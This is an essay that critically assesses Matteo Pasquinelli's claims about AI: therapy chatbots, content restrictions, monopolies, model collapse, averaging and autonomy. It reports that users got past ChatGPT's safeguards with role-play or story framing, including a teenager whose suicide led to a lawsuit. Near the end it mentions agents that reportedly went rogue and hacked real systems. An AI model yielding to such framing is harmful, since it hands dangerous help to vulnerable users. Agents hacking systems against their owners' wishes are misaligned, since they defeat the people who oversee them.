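Anderson had read Reddit posts by people who called ChatGPT the best therapist they had ever had. Pasquinelli said he was "very skeptical", but he thought this was the most important point in the discussion. In his view, nobody can define intelligence without implicitly defining madness. He said ChatGPT shows that mental problems are collective problems "encoded in language", and that a corporate machine now claims knowledge of them.

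When asked why ChatGPT wouldn't work well as a therapist, Pasquinelli answered that it "has been trained only by books, right?" He added that psychotherapy also deals with a person's environment and physical circumstances.

The answer to his question is no. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists the training mix for GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Books made up about 16% of it and web pages more than 80%, including pages that Reddit users had linked to. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI then paid people to write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Others ranked the model's answers. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and adjusted ChatGPT to score well with it.

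Pasquinelli had told Anderson earlier that workers in the Global South "fix and train" AI models. It is odd that he forgot this labour here, because the paid trainers are some of the best evidence for his theory. He also told Anderson that he saw little need for field research at companies such as OpenAI because he already knew enough about the genealogy of the algorithms, but he couldn't have learned from that what went into the training data.

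His point about a person's surroundings doesn't depend on the mistake. A chatbot trained on millions of forum posts still can't see that a patient has stopped washing or lives with a violent partner. But that doesn't mean talking to one can't help. Trials have found that even reading self-help books can help with depression. And if mental problems are encoded in language, as he had just said, a machine trained on language should be able to deal with them to some extent.

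In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. The trial included 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, significantly more than among people on the waiting list.

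This is good evidence against the view that a machine limited to language can't do therapy at all. It is much weaker evidence for the Reddit users' opinion of ChatGPT, because Therabot was a specialised system, staff watched its conversations for signs of danger, and the trial didn't compare it with a human therapist. Feeling understood also proves little, since people confided even in ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot Pasquinelli mentioned, which mostly turned their statements back into questions.

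### Content restrictions and the Lumière train

Anderson then said that ChatGPT had begun to refuse psychological questions and refer people to professionals, though users could get around such limits by asking it to play a role or help with a story. Pasquinelli replied that tricking AI isn't difficult "if you have a good sense of humor". He thought that people who look for these unprotected gaps are learning how a statistical model of culture works.

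Pasquinelli linked the restrictions partly to the power of a few large companies. But when Anderson asked the reason for them, he said, "Because it's a new form of pornography." He compared AI to the Lumière brothers' film of an approaching train, whose first audience supposedly ran out of the room. He said the image was too explicit for them, but people later learned to watch films calmly. He expected AI's imitation of culture to shock people only at first, too. He said each new medium has taught people to distrust images, and AI is "expanding our field of disbelief".

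The story is probably a legend. The film historian Martin Loiperdinger looked for contemporary reports of a panic and found none, and the train film wasn't on the programme of the Lumières' first public screening in December 1895. People do get used to new media, so the comparison could still hold without the anecdote. But disbelief has a drawback, since a politician caught on a genuine recording can now call it a fake.

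The comparison does not explain the restrictions. Instructions for a petrol bomb, Anderson's own example, are as dangerous in the hands of a calm user as a shocked one, so companies would still have reason to restrict them once users had calmed down. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. The New York Times reported that he had got past ChatGPT's safeguards by telling it he was writing a story, the kind of trick Anderson and Pasquinelli had discussed. OpenAI announced parental controls soon afterwards.

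### Medicine and the humanities

Pasquinelli did see benefits, "but only under strict human supervision". In medicine, statistical models could find patterns of symptoms, and in the humanities they could map how styles of art, design and fashion developed. The second example is in tension with his statement, made while discussing skull measurement and IQ tests, that "any form of knowledge reduction is racist". A statistical map of painting also reduces each work to a few numbers. He evidently doesn't object to that, so his objection must be to how people use the numbers.

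He has strong support on medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each breast scan, and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decisions. They found 29% more cancers than when two radiologists read every scan, as is usual, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

But supervision of this kind is also labour, and employers can cut back on it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all code changes without comment both before and after the order to double output, but the share on which a reviewer wrote anything fell from 39% to 21%.

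## Talks and interviews of 2024 and 2025: monopolies, language models and model collapse

On 29 May 2024 Pasquinelli discussed the book in Lisbon at Human Entities, a series of talks on culture and AI. The description in *Human Entities 2024* (Human Entities Podcast, 2024) repeats the Cambridge announcement's sentence about Babbage's engines, but changes the modern example from image recognition and surveillance to "the recent Large Language Models such as ChatGPT".

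ChatGPT was by then the AI that most people had used, so the change made sense. But the book's survey stops in the 1960s, and the new wording implies an argument about ChatGPT that the book mostly doesn't make. That argument had to come from Pasquinelli's later work. The Lisbon conversation exists as a 75-minute recording without a transcript.

His research project, AIMODELS, moved in the same direction. AIMODELS's *Symposia* includes a workshop he chaired in summer 2024 on work, language and the "global monopoly of Large Language Models". The workshop's programme cites the linguist Leonard Bloomfield, who held that people can divide labour only because they have language. This links work to ChatGPT more directly than the perceptron does, since a model trained on language also learns some of how people coordinate their jobs. But if dividing labour depends on language, the division of labour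 can't be the source of everything a model learns from language, which is a difficulty for the labour theory.

### The monopoly argument

Toni Navarro's interview for the Spanish outlet El Salto came out three weeks after the Lisbon talk. Its headline came from Pasquinelli's remark that the problem with AI was monopolies, not intelligence. His website also lists interviews with Giovanni Fava, a colleague at Ca' Foscari, for MicroMega in April 2024 and with Mattia Pello for Swiss-Italian radio in August 2025, but it gives no summary of either.

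That summer he told Anderson that only a few big companies and superpowers, "basically, China and the US", can develop AI, because it takes a huge infrastructure, computing power and a lot of data. In his account, digital culture began in the 1990s with democratic hopes and then drifted towards monopolies such as Google and Amazon. The same networks produced the surplus of information from which AI grew.

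Pasquinelli is right about the cost of training AI models. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it rises about eightyfold in five years, an increase few universities or small firms could afford.

However, "oligarchical model", another phrase Pasquinelli used with Anderson, fits the result better than "monopoly", because a few rich firms can compete fiercely while everyone else stays out. "Monopoly" is the wrong word because several companies sell competing models. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and a single seller would have had little reason to cut prices so fast. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek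 also released a strong model that anyone could download.

Pasquinelli also has an argument about what these firms own that doesn't depend on how many of them there are. In *La vita non è un test di Turing* ("Life is not a Turing test"), a later essay for MicroMega, he wrote that AI mechanises the "general intellect", a Marxist term for the knowledge a society holds in common, and creates a monopoly over it. *AI MODELS*, the mission statement of the AIMODELS project, calls this knowledge extractivism, meaning that companies take cultural heritage and everyday communication as raw material for AI. The 2024 workshop programme compares it to mining and finance, where owners collect rent on something that other people need.

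The comparison with mining is imperfect because a text, unlike ore, is still there for rivals to use after a model has trained on it. The damage is more likely to come later, if people stop writing new texts. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to the other sites, as programmers took their questions to a model trained partly on Stack Overflow's old answers.

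### His remedies

Pasquinelli is much less specific about what to do. He told Anderson that he didn't expect AI to improve society without political change and a break-up of the present economy, in which "the composition of labor cracks". "Composition" is the *operaismo* term for how a workforce is made up and organised. He had already written in the book's conclusion that the first step is political, not technological, and concerns the wage system and property rights the machines depend on.

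The MicroMega essay is more concrete, but mostly about schools. In an anonymous written exam, the examiner judges answers without knowing who gave them, which makes it easy for AI to pass. Pasquinelli expects institutions to return to assessing students in person. He also doubts that removing bias from AI would be enough, since a model that treated every race, gender and class fairly could still sort workers into skilled and unskilled.

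None of this settles whether governments should break up the large companies or build public data centres. A tax or public ownership would suit Pasquinelli's theory better than payments to copyright holders. In September 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Such payments go to particular authors and publishers. But if AI's raw material is everybody's knowledge, including that of truck drivers who have never published anything, these payments miss most of the people who produced it.

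The contract that Hollywood screenwriters won in September 2023, after a strike of almost five months, is an example closer to Pasquinelli's idea of changing labour relations first. It bars studios from requiring writers to use AI but sets no rules for how engineers should design it.

### Model collapse

On 27 October 2025 Pasquinelli spoke at e-flux in Brooklyn with Jonathan Beller, a media theorist at the Pratt Institute, and Brian Kuan Wood, an editor of e-flux journal. The announcement, e-flux's *World Collapse and the Limits of AI Extractivism* (2025), contains a much bolder claim about language models than his earlier interviews. It describes them as "struggling to generate meaningful outputs" because of model collapse (a degradation of their training data) and a scarcity of the human labour that makes them look intelligent. The text is unsigned, so the wording may not be his.

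Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced model collapse in a 2023 preprint and published it in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Each round starts with 100 random samples from the current curve, and their average and variance (a measure of spread) define the curve for the next round.

The curve gets narrower because each sample's average lies in the middle of that particular sample, so the spread around it comes out slightly too small. With *n* samples per round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is

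*(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance*

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, to 90% of the original after 10 rounds, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Most runs end below that average, with a median of about 13%, because a few runs with high variance pull it up. Statisticians can correct for the 1% bias, but random errors still accumulate from round to round and usually narrow the curve.

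Rare kinds of text disappear first. If one text in a thousand uses a certain dialect, a random sample of 100 texts has a 90% chance of containing no text in that dialect. A model trained only on such a sample can't pass the dialect on to the next model.

Shumailov and colleagues saw something similar in a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

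The bell curve collapses because every round discards all the earlier data. If 50 of the 100 samples in each round are drawn from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its starting value. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. They also proved that in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first-round value if the data accumulates. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

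Artificial data can still do harm without causing a collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small share of it can limit how much a model gains from a larger training set. Companies therefore have a good reason to filter the data they collect, and they do. For mathematics and programming, they also have models generate many answers and reward them for those that pass a check. Unlike in the bell-curve example, the check adds information that the model's output didn't contain.

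Taken literally, the claim was wrong when e-flux published it. Three months earlier, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The claim also contradicts the announcement's previous sentence, which credits language models with a "powerful capacity for translation and text generation in all idioms".

The claim that human material is scarce has more support. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. But running short of new text is a different problem from model collapse, since the old text is still available.

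e-flux also offered the collapse as a metaphor for a crisis of knowledge extractivism and of world trade, in which American cultural power and "Global English" are reaching their limits. A metaphor doesn't have to be literally true, but it isn't evidence about the economy either. In the month of the event, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2025, which is slower than before the pandemic but hardly stagnation. And whatever is wrong with world trade, economies don't run down for the reason a bell curve does.

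The decline of Stack Overflow would have made a better argument. It shows how AI companies could weaken a source they depend on, and researchers can measure whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.

### Superintelligence and the average mind

Pasquinelli had told Caffoni in the UMBAU interview that AI developers often expect automation to "escalate into a sort of autonomous superintelligence". His project's mission statement lists superintelligence among the "myths" it opposes. In the MicroMega essay he explains why, arguing that AI mechanises the *average* intelligence of a society. Systems such as ChatGPT make predictions from average values in digital archives, so he sees them as a statistical model of the average person, without the extremes.

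This confuses an average over people with an average person. Suppose 101 people each independently answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

Language-model techniques can produce the same effect. Edwin Zhang and colleagues, in *Transcendence* (2024), trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it reached a rating of about 1500. The players made different mistakes, and the model avoided many of them by choosing the most likely move. Training on checked answers can take a model further from the average, because it rewards a correct solution even if almost nobody would have found it.

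Pasquinelli comes close to accepting this elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that AI is truly superhuman because it embodies culture as a collective actor. No single worker knows what all workers know together, so a machine that could use all that knowledge might well outperform any individual. His theory is about where AI's abilities come from and sets no limit on them.

### Autonomous AI in 2026

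The Pro qm launch text of December 2023 called autonomous AI "pure fantasy". In October 2026, a year after the Brooklyn event, AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science.

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, and each condition involves at most three variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Computer scientists had found methods that need only about 1.31ⁿ steps, but if the hypothesis is true, no method can avoid exponential growth.

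OpenAI's model showed that one can. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, had checked the proof released with the result, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models had found the core algorithm with no human input.

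If "autonomous" means able to solve a very hard problem without a person directing the steps, autonomous AI is no longer a fantasy. The result also counts against the Nooscope, a map of AI's limits and accompanying manifesto in which Pasquinelli and Joler (2021) wrote that AI replaces knowledge of causes with "automated correlations" and often takes the form of a "statistical hallucination". The model may have found the algorithm statistically, but the proof is valid either way.

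The manifesto objected to a different kind of autonomy. Its opening, reposted as *AI as instrument of knowledge extractivism* (Joler and Pasquinelli, 2025), rejected the idea of AI as a political form "autonomous from society and the human". The 3-SAT results don't refute this objection, because Anthropic built the model, paid for its chips and decided to publish the algorithm, and the model had learned from generations of human mathematics. The results also don't show whether such a system is conscious, if that is what someone means by autonomous.

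Villarreal (2026) takes the opposite view of AI's prospects in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, an essay for the socialist magazine Cosmonaut. It appeared four days before OpenAI released its refutation. Villarreal thinks current methods are on track for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines at least as capable as humans across all tasks, and he expects it by 2040. He accepts that there is an investment bubble and that AI's mathematical breakthroughs have mostly come from using known techniques in new places, but he points out that machines couldn't do this a year earlier.

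He opens by criticizing an editorial in the magazine n+1 and the linguist Emily Bender, who calls language models "stochastic parrots". He isn't replying to Pasquinelli. He borrows the scholar Leif Weatherby's term "remainder humanism" for the habit of defining as human whatever machines can't yet do. His argument rests partly on the contested philosophical view that using language *is* thinking. A series of mathematical results makes his forecast harder to dismiss but doesn't prove that view.

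Villarreal also mentions AI agents that went rogue and hacked real computer systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such agents depend on society in the ways Pasquinelli describes, since they run on chips that people own and learned from human work. But a system can depend on its owners and still act against their wishes, much as an employee can steal from his employer. Pasquinelli's argument that AI is not autonomous from society therefore does not show that people can control it.

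Pasquinelli's remark to Caffoni that AI can't capture "the metaphor of a poet" is a fairly clear case of remainder humanism. His labour theory doesn't depend on this claim. If all labour is logic, and all labour passes knowledge into machines, the theory implies no point at which automation has to stop. He could accept Villarreal's forecast and still object to who owns the machines.
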